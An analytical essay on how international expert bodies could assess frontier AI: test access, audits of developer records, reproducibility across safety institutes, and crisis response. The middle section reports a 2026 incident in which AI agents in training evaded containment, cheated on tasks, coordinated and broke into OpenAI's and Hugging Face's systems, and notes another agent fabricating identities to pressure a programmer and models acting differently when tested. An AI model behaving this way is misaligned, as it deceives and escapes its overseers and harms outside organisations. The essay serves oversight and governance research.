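Testers also need enough time. Britain's institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. However much access testers have, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

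Inspectors could go further and read the developer's internal records, such as test logs, incident reports and minutes of the meeting that approved the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind, in which auditors would spend several months interviewing staff, rerunning a sample of the company's tests, and confirming that the model they examined was the one customers were using. They might discover that the company had run a test five times and published the best result, or that managers had ignored their own release rules. They would probably miss a training run that the company had hidden, because auditors at this level assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

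The strongest check is continuing access, which would let auditors watch training runs and release decisions as they happen, for years, because developers keep changing their models. In the most demanding version that Brundage and colleagues propose, several independent teams would make unannounced visits, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They think this could be reliable enough for the United States and China to check each other's compliance with an agreement. In January 2026 they considered this version infeasible, but thought it might be possible by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

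Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a few weeks of testing costs $300,000 to $600,000, an audit of internal records $1 million or more, and continuing access several million dollars a year. A leading developer could afford any of these, so the harder problem is probably finding enough qualified people. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand, but they are unusually frank about what each kind of audit would miss.

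### When several teams run the same test

Repeating a test helps only if two competent teams would get roughly the same result from the same model. The AI safety institutes have tested whether their own teams do.

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same set of school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams then shared their code and logs, and found that their software extracted the model's answers in different ways and set different limits on how much it could write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to Britain's 94.8% and the American 96.4%.

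On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the model. It scored 73.3% with Britain's instructions, 77.5% with Singapore's and 82.7% with the American team's. The American team had spent longer improving its instructions and had told the model to reason step by step. None of these scores is wrong, so it is risky to rely on a single figure. A developer that wanted a model to look harmless could test it for dangerous abilities with a basic prompt and report the result truthfully.

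*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that looked at which testing choices matter most. The British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models two sets of hacking challenges, one with 40 tasks and the other with 79. They varied the wording of the instructions, the tools, the randomness of the models' output and the amount of text the models could process. Most of these changes made little difference, although more randomness made one model worse. The choice of challenge set mattered far more. An expert body that receives a hacking score should therefore first ask which test produced it.

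The strictest comparison came in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes agreed on 12 office tasks and then each built its own system for running them. In one task, an AI agent had to email a meeting summary to everyone who had attended, including people from another company, while leaving out a note about possibly suing that company. Both institutes tested the same three models and ran each task ten times per model.

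A run counted as a full success only if the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model fully succeeded in 58.3% of runs in Singapore and 35.0% in South Korea. With 60 runs on each side, chance alone would seldom produce such a large gap. The two institutes' results were within five percentage points of each other for the other two models on these tasks and for all three models on the South Korean tasks.

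The details of the large gap are more reassuring than the headline figures. On those six tasks, the model handled the data safely in all of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of South Korea's. The institutes' disagreement was almost entirely about how often the model did the job correctly, so a minister asking whether it leaked secrets would have received much the same answer from both.

Even this agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent results. Both institutes used the same AI model to grade the runs, so both results could contain its mistakes, although people also reviewed a tenth of the runs. If two teams report different scores for a frontier model, an expert body should ask both for their code and logs, as the three institutes did in 2024, rather than assume that one team is dishonest.

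### A trial with 153 novices

Outsiders who repeat a developer's test also adopt its assumptions. Most tests of biological risk measure how well a model answers questions, but governments want to know whether an untrained person could do anything dangerous with the answers.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know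 which group each participant was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which is not a meaningful difference. But the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of that time therefore probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely. Too few people finished for the trial to provide much evidence about small differences in who could complete the whole sequence.

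None of the researchers lists a developer as an employer, and they chose a question that a company's own test scores could not answer. The result also doesn't fit either side of the argument well. The effect was smaller than the models' impressive scores on biology tests alone would suggest, but people who dismissed the risk still have to explain the progress on the intermediate steps.

The weakness of this evidence is its age. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the paper came out in February 2026. A standing body that wanted this kind of evidence would have to get someone to run a similar trial every year or so, and the results would still apply to models several months old. Researchers also need versions of the models without filters, which presumably requires the developers' help.

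### Checking a sample of records

Experts can learn about a model from tests and trials. But to check a claim about the company, such as how often its safeguards failed last year, they need to look at its records, and there may be far too many to read.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 incident records and 5% of them are false, perhaps because staff described serious failures as harmless. If an auditor checks 59 records at random, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The audit therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

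The auditor needs to read few records, and would need almost the same number if the developer had ten million. The number rises quickly if false records are rarer. For the same chance of finding one, the auditor has to read 299 records if 1% are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are false.

A clean sample makes it unlikely that 5% or more of the records are false, but some still could be. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread carelessness or dishonesty, but it will probably miss a single disaster. If one of the 10,000 records conceals the theft of a model, a sample of 59 has a 0.6% chance of including it.

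The calculation also depends on the auditor drawing the sample, a condition that a developer could easily break. A developer that chooses the 59 records itself can pick sound ones, and the audit then shows only that those 59 are sound.

The other condition is that the auditor samples from complete records. Suppose the company removes 400 of its 500 false records before the audit. The auditor then samples from 9,600 records, of which 100 are false, and the chance of finding one falls from 95% to 46%. If the company removes all 500, the auditor finds none and reports a perfect result. In either case, the auditor cannot tell from the sample that records were removed.

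Auditors therefore need a way to count the records without relying on the company. They could compare its list of incidents with customer complaints, or its list of training runs with a cloud provider's bills for computing power. An expert body on AI might not know what to ask for, whereas SAGO at least knew that 508 sequences were missing, because researchers had uploaded them to a Chinese database that had not released them.

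The auditor must also be able to recognise a false record. An auditor who recognises only half of the false records has a 78% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 59, so the body has good reason to send people who understand the technology.

### Who has which access today

The bodies that advise the most governments have the weakest access to AI models and records. The table shows the strongest check each body can usually make.

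| Body | What it can see | Why it can see it | Strongest usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and International AI Safety Report | Published claims, methods and test results | Anyone can | Reading a documented method |
| UK AI Security Institute | Some models before release | Developers agree to it | Repeat test |
| US government's testing centre | Models from five leading developers before release, often with fewer safeguards | Developers agree to it | Repeat test |
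| Private testing organisations | Whatever the developer's contract allows | Developers agree to it | Repeat test, sometimes with a few internal records |
| EU AI Office, with help from its scientific panel | Documents and models that it demands from developers | The AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | Inspection of records |

None of them has the kind of continuing access that Brundage and colleagues describe. The EU has the strongest legal position, but its code of practice doesn't define the "appropriate" access that outside testers should have. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a sudden leap in abilities might require white-box access. This seems sensible, but someone has to judge the size of the leap before testing starts.

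*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) points out that the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers. The American one has obtained a lot of access without them. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements and that the centre had no permanent legal standing.

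Outsiders can do little to judge this work. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. By November the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

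A minister in Brazil who hears that the Americans found a model safe cannot read the method or tell who approved the announcement, even if the testing was very good. For that minister, a limited test with a published method could be better evidence than a secret in-depth inspection.

### Secret data and public conclusions

Deeper access also creates risks. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers who see a model's word probabilities may be able to infer its size and design, which competitors would like to know. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Someone who tests models for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

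Most of the remedies are ordinary practice in other industries. The developer can give testers temporary accounts that close automatically, log every file they open, and let them read the most sensitive documents only in a room on its premises. Testers can also analyse a model through an interface without copying it. More ambitious software would let them compute a result from data they never see. In March 2026 the American centre began working on confidential evaluation with OpenMined, a nonprofit, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Charnock and colleagues think such tools must handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them widely.

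Protecting the data is easier than persuading people to believe a conclusion when they cannot see the evidence. Financial auditors have the same problem. They read a company's private accounts and publish a short opinion, and investors mostly rely on it because auditors follow known standards and can be punished for lying. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

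They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. In the more demanding audits, the company would not pay the auditors. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Without these rules, developers could look for a lenient auditor, and the public would have no way to notice.

The public version should state how much time and what access the experts had, and how they chose what to examine. It should also list what they asked for and did not get. SAGO did this, so readers can tell that its failure to find a laboratory accident does not rule one out. Reporting only "we found no evidence of an accident" would have been accurate but badly misleading.

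The UN Panel could check a developer's records by choosing two or three members without industry ties, from countries with different interests, and having them sign confidentiality agreements. A few Panel members work for technology companies, and no developer would open its files to a competitor's employee. If an American and a Chinese expert read the same records and agreed on a statement about them, their statement would convince more people than an announcement by either government. This would be very hard to arrange, because both governments treat some of this information as a matter of national security.

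In a more modest arrangement, the Panel's experts could choose 59 records at random, and a vetted inspector from the developer's own country could read them and report how many were false. The foreign experts would see no secrets, and the developer could not choose the sample. But the experts would still have to trust the inspector, and someone would still have to check that the list of records was complete.

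## Can such a body respond fast enough when something goes wrong?

In July 2026, the UN Panel faced the first incident serious enough to require inspecting a developer's records, but it had no way to do so. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps, and the agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test.

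The Panel published its assessment as its first thematic brief on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. That is quick for 40 unpaid experts who have to agree on a text, but the break-in at Hugging Face lasted only about four and a half days and was over before the public knew of it.

### Sixty-two days

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led security staff to the company's own agents, and on 21 July OpenAI said publicly that those agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. One OpenAI team had noticed some unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. About eight weeks therefore passed between the first sign and the disclosure,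 nearly as long as the Panel later took, and no outside adviser could have shortened that delay.

Analysts outside the UN commented much sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took 16 days. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), its analysts placed this and two similar sets of incidents at Level 2 on a scale of loss of control from 0 to 5, and asked useful questions, such as who else the agents had reached. But OpenAI had revealed only the day before that its agents had been working together, and the outside investigators who later put the number of agents at about 1,200 had not finished. A body that had committed itself to an explanation in the first two weeks might well have had to withdraw it.

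Members of Congress acted even faster, introducing two bills on powerful AI systems two days after the disclosure, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Anything the Panel wrote in September came too late to shape those drafts.

| Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 5 days before | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
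| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI says its agents were responsible |
| 23 July | 2 | Members of Congress introduce two bills |
| 29 July | 8 | Outside investigators start work at OpenAI |
| 6 August | 16 | IST publishes its rating |
| 26 August | 36 | OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports |
| 21 September | 62 | The UN Panel publishes its brief |

### What the Panel had to work with

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR, and wider research, according to the summary of the brief. The companies' accounts and METR's report were public. The Panel mentions no logs, interviews or tests of its own, so a careful reader of the same documents could apparently have known as much about the incident as the Panel did.

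The Panel added an explanation of the incident. An AI system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more capable. But if a system is competently pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its users want, which researchers call misalignment, greater capability can make things worse because the system gets better at reaching that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages in which the Panel treats the incident as a documented example of misalignment. A minister without AI specialists would probably not have got this explanation from the companies' technical reports.

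The Panel also separated its findings from its extrapolation, which it had not done clearly in July. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It described what had happened separately from how the same mechanisms might lead to greater harm in more capable agents. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and said this uncertainty was not evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

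The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was less careful in its press release, where it declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The incident alone does not support that claim, because OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software that its customers' models run under, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

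OpenAI has an obvious interest in this account, and it had improved the monitoring with hindsight. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, objects that recognising bad behaviour in one record is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions. Still, failing to switch on a safeguard is different from having an agent defeat it, and some readers of the press release will have missed the difference.

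The text had little formal review. The Panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates alongside the earlier versions. The press release mentions no outside scientific review. It also prints one sentence of a member's quotation twice, which suggests some haste. Limited review is reasonable for a brief that has to be timely, as long as the Panel does go back and correct it. A few outside reviewers with a three-day deadline would have added little delay.

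### Six days in OpenAI's offices

METR, the testing organisation, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, ran the only outside investigation. OpenAI set the terms, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Three researchers could read the agents' logs only at the company's premises in San Francisco. OpenAI first gave them two days and then asked them back twice, for six days in all.

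*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, but the agents had been communicating without permission since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in a short post of the same title, says the agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. A government would want answers to these questions. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, thinks the attack on OpenAI's own systems is probably better evidence of how serious the incident was than the part his colleagues could study.

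The investigators also could not question the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. Readers quote this restriction in the comments on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, and some object to calling the work independent. METR took no payment, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI at OpenAI's expense. OpenAI could remove passages from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the exceptions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

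OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, so the three researchers used AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the incident, and Wijk found it "very credulous" about the agents' justifications. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading description. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

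The Panel's account of why the agents acted as they did relies on indirect evidence. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, a model summarised them, three people checked what they could, and the Panel read the result. This is good enough to establish that the agents cheated and cooperated, since the transcripts record what they did, but it is much weaker evidence about their motives.

Even so, the extra days made a large difference. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, said the team's view of the incident changed greatly over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the Panel would have based its brief on a worse account.

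### Does the criticism hold up?

On 6 October Tucker and colleagues attacked the brief for its choice of case, its framing, its remedies and the secrecy of the Panel behind it.

They asked why the Panel had started with this incident, and why it treated AI agents as a new kind of problem when the causes included ordinary failures of security and oversight. The choice of incident is easy to defend, because governments were already reacting to it and it was not unique. Anthropic had searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models reached other organisations' real systems. But in its announcement the Panel explained only why the incident matters, not why it took up this subject before child safety or the others it had listed in July.

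The objection to the framing is more serious. Tucker and colleagues argue that the system did what its builders set it up to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few limits, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They say the Panel instead presented corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery about the model.

OpenAI's own figures partly support this. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the Hugging Face break-in, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI had given its agents many tasks that may have been impossible, and had left its monitoring off.

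The Panel did address these points. It wrote that the incident exposed failures in isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, all of which were the companies' responsibility. It also warned that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour that follows from corporate choices. Its main explanation, that training can reward the wrong behaviour, is close to the critics' view, and the two sides disagree more about who should be held responsible than about the cause. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating had become more common during a training run, which fits both accounts.

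Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case against some of the Panel's language. The Panel wrote that certain agents "willingly" risked their own reward for the benefit of the group, which claims more about the agents' motives than a transcript can show. But the critics go too far if they mean that the transcripts contain no useful information. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal what it "wants", but a security team should read it if it helps to predict what the agent will do next.

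The Panel discusses liability, although its critics' heading on remedies is "a technical fix, not liability". The Panel calls civil liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, then raises the difficulties of deciding who caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and what happens if the losses are too large for one firm. It also reviews incident reporting and independent scrutiny, which are not technical fixes. Tucker and colleagues would prefer a firmer endorsement of liability, but the Panel could hardly give one because it is not allowed to prescribe policy.

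They also dislike the Panel's statement that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood of outcomes such as human extinction. The statement is fair, but a minister has no basis for judging the risk unless the Panel also gives the range of experts' estimates.

The complaint about secrecy is the strongest. The press release does not name the members who drafted the brief or say whether anyone dissented. It also does not say whether the members who work for OpenAI's competitors took part, which readers of a document about one company's failure should know.

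### Three earlier crises

A brief issued after two months is useful, but too slow to serve as crisis advice. In March 2026 Chatham House, a London think tank, reviewed three crises relevant to what such advice would require: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, and COVID-19.

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value what they held. The European Central Bank lent banks almost €95 billion the same day. It could act that quickly because it already had the legal power, the money and a direct line to the banks. Regulators took far longer to understand the crisis. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, they could not quickly work out which other firms stood to lose money, because the records of who owed what were scattered among the firms. A government facing an AI incident would also struggle to get information,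 and it would lack the central bank's powers.

From 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The health department had a plan for such an attack. According to Britain's National Audit Office, it had never tested the plan with local health organisations, so they did not know whom to tell, and some reported the attack to the police. Staff who had lost their email used WhatsApp on their own phones. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher acting without any request from government, did most to stop the spread that day.

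The most useful example from COVID-19 may be a protocol for studying hospital patients with any new infection, which researchers wrote after the 2009 influenza pandemic. British researchers had their version approved years before they needed it. They activated it on 17 January 2020, two weeks before Britain confirmed its first cases, and by 19 April they had data on more than 20,000 patients. They did not have to negotiate consent, questions and access during the emergency, unlike METR and Redwood, who had to do so with OpenAI. An equivalent for AI would be an access agreement that developers sign in advance and that takes effect when a serious incident occurs.

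### Whom to call, and when

To advise governments in a crisis, an expert body needs a roster of people who will come when called, with their phone numbers and signed confidentiality terms. In September the UN Secretary-General encouraged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, but that invitation does not amount to a roster.

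The body also needs a long list of specialists to call. Suppose each specialist in reading agents' logs has an even chance of being free on a given day. Five names then give a 97% chance of reaching at least one, since 0.5^5 is about 3%. But if each specialist also has an even chance of being ruled out by a conflict of interest with the developer involved, the chance that a given specialist is both free and eligible falls to one in four. The body then needs eleven names to have a 95% chance of finding someone. Even that is optimistic, because in a real emergency the developers will be calling the same people.

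Deciding what should trigger the call is harder. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) describes a study of AI-enabled terrorism that defines a major event by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. These thresholds are clear, but the Hugging Face incident fell far below them, so a crisis body that waited for such losses would not have responded to it.

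Reporting laws might not have helped either. Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also conclude that governments need better rules on sharing information. But an expert quoted by UVA Darden warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily and leave everyone knowing less.

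A trigger based on behaviour would go off far more often. In May 2026 METR published a review of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If 40 experts had been called together for each one, they would soon have stopped coming. Two thresholds would work better. A small team could investigate incidents that meet IST's Level 2, which requires that agents have reached real systems and that several warning signs support the same conclusion. The full group could meet if there were evidence that the activity was continuing, spreading or causing serious harm.

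The small team would often start by asking all other developers to search their records for the same pattern. Anthropic searched its own records without an official request, and one of the cases it found dated from April. Other developers may be slower to look.

### Practice

IST ran two exercises in April and June 2025 about a sudden loss of control at a leading AI company. They showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. A year later, IST found the same conditions in all the incidents it examined: some safety filters were off, nobody was watching in real time, and the agents could reach the internet. The weakness had been found in time but not fixed, as also happened after Britain's 2016 pandemic exercise.

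Experts can also prepare without an exercise. The Harvard study is a "pre-mortem", in which researchers imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, hopes it will help prevent such a disaster or speed up an informed discussion afterwards. Casper and his co-authors expect the most likely source to be an openly downloadable model, or one that a company has safeguarded poorly. An adviser who had read the study would know to ask immediately whether anyone could still withdraw the model.

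A standing body could write several such studies in quiet years. Diplomats and specialists have started to discuss who should do this work. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers a meeting with closed sessions on the institutions and infrastructure needed for serious AI incidents.

### One body or two?

The main argument for having one body handle both regular assessments and emergencies is that few people understand frontier models well enough to advise on them. Those who have spent years assessing the evidence will also recognize more quickly what is new about an incident. A separate crisis group would have to learn this from them while the incident was unfolding.

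The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, shows that one organisation can respond quickly to an accident and take longer to determine its cause. It keeps investigators on call who can leave for a crash site within hours. It normally publishes a preliminary report within about a month, which gives the facts without naming a cause. The full report, with the cause, often takes more than a year. People accept that the board knows little at first because it doesn't claim to know more in the preliminary report.

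METR wants something similar for AI. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, it proposes that companies log incidents and that independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and study the training data, which METR could not do at OpenAI. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be a natural candidate for this work, but it also knows from direct experience what investigators miss without such access.

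But investigating quickly is different from advising during an emergency. In the first hours, a minister will ask whether the attack is still going on, whether hospitals should disconnect their computers, and whether the developer should shut the model down. The answers depend on logs that the Panel cannot see, and some of the answers will be wrong. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts unless they can show that the alarm is false. Forty people in different time zones could not reach a consensus that quickly.

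Hurried advice could also damage the Panel's slower work. If the Panel wrongly told governments that an incident was under control, its annual report would lose some of its authority, and its members would have a reason to defend what they had said. Health agencies mostly avoid this by convening a separate emergency committee from a permanent roster, and the same approach could work for AI.

A team of perhaps five to ten people who have practised working together, drawn from the AI safety institutes and outside specialists, would then give the urgent advice. The UN Panel would keep the roster under review, agree the thresholds in advance and write the pre-mortems. After an incident, it would do what it did in September, preferably with a short factual note in the first month.

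The institutes are not always neutral, though. On 4 August Britain's institute published a report on agents that had misbehaved during its own testing, including one that invented online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. IST praised the report as the fullest of the three disclosures it examined, but an institute should not lead an investigation into an incident in its own tests. Another country's institute would have to lead it, and governments would need to agree on that beforehand.

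Even a well-prepared team would need access, which outside the EU mostly depends on the developer's invitation. OpenAI gave outsiders access in 2026, but it decided when they could start and which week they could examine.

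## Do governments act on what expert bodies tell them?

In March 2026 António Guterres told the members of the UN Panel that their work would help decision-makers first agree on the facts and then find solutions that work, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Expert bodies have often got decision-makers to agree on the facts. But finding solutions depends on much besides the experts, and in other fields it has taken anywhere from a few years to several decades.

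### Three kinds of influence

An expert body can have three effects. Officials may cite it, negotiators may stop disputing a point because of it, or a government may make a decision it would not otherwise have made.

Citations in speeches, laws and official papers are easy to search for, but they are weak evidence that the advice influenced a decision. A minister who has already decided what to do will quote whichever report supports that decision.

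Showing that an assessment changed what negotiators treat as settled requires comparing their arguments before and after it. If delegates who used to dispute a finding now argue only about who should pay, the assessment probably had an effect. Another sign is that negotiators copy the experts' terms or figures into an agreement.

The hardest kind of influence to prove is that advice changed a decision. Suppose a government restricts a type of AI model soon after an expert panel warns about it. If officials had already drafted the restriction before the warning, the panel may have had no effect. If the same alarming incident prompted both the warning and the restriction, the government might have acted anyway. Better evidence would be minutes in which officials give the assessment as their reason, or a government's reversal of a position it had been defending. Researchers can rarely compare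 governments that received an assessment with others that did not, because an international report reaches all of them at once.

### Ozone

The experts who advise governments on ozone have the best record. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British researchers had reported two years earlier. Governments at first agreed only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century.

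They also gave experts a permanent role in the treaty. Article 6 requires governments to review the controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. Based on a review, governments can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by agreeing on an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new round of ratification. To add a chemical, they need an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

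The Montreal Protocol's first assessment panels reported in 1989. They concluded that the Antarctic ozone hole would persist even if every country complied with the treaty, and that repairing it would require ending the use of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) and controlling two solvents the treaty did not cover. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFCs and most uses of halons by 2000, and they added both solvents to the treaty. In 1992, after another assessment, they brought the rich countries' deadline for CFCs forward to 1996. The treaty changes match the panels' conclusions so closely that the assessments very probably influenced the decisions.

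There were other causes too. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-organised review by more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

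The quick reversal is strong evidence that the science mattered, but other things also helped. DuPont was already working on substitutes, and a ban would create a market for them. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. An equally clear assessment of a chemical with hundreds of makers and no substitute would probably have achieved much less.

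### Climate

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, which they agreed in 1992. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) count this as a success in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, although they accept that the IPCC may not have been the main reason for the convention. Climate negotiators now seldom dispute the IPCC's findings, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990.

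Doubts about the science explain only part of this. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators could support the resolution whether or not they accepted the science, because it was about cost and fairness.

The underlying problem is that a country bears the cost of its own emissions cuts while most of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose a cut would cost a country £10 billion and prevent £30 billion of damage worldwide, but only 2% of that damage would have fallen on the country itself. The world would gain, but the country would be paying £10 billion to save itself £600 million. Better evidence for the £30 billion would not change this calculation. It changes if other countries agree to make cuts as well, or if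 the cut becomes cheaper, as it has where solar power now costs less than coal. CFCs were much easier to give up than fossil fuels, because refrigerators and spray cans could work without them, while fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy.

Some climate decisions can be clearly traced to expert advice. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on warming of 1.5°C. A week later British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the country should tighten its 2050 target in response. The advisers recommended cutting net emissions to zero, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019. The report therefore changed a decision, though setting a target is much easier than meeting it.

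Governments also influence expert bodies. They adopted the 1.5°C goal in Paris in 2015 and then invited the IPCC to study it. Hughes and colleagues describe the goal as one that negotiators produced and IPCC authors then had to assess.

The Paris Agreement also gave IPCC reports a formal use. Every five years, governments use them as the best available science to judge their collective progress in a "global stocktake". The result is supposed to inform their next national plans. This resembles the ozone treaty's reviews, but the link between the review and policy is weaker, because each government writes its own plan and can leave it much as it was.

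AI partly resembles both cases. As with CFCs, a few companies make most of the product. But those companies have no substitute that would earn them the same money at less risk, and a government that slows its own developers bears the cost while other countries share the safety benefits. Scientific agreement alone would probably not be enough to make governments act on AI either.

### Fourteen people who know the IPCC

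Hughes and colleagues wrote their study for the planners of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. They invited 28 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it, and 14 took part in roundtables and interviews. They also drew on Hannah Hughes's research since 2008, which includes more than 40 interviews and observation of IPCC meetings.

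Accounts from people who have given years to the IPCC are a good way to learn how it works. They are less useful for judging how much it has changed policy, because the researchers did not try to measure that and these people are likely to think the IPCC worthwhile.

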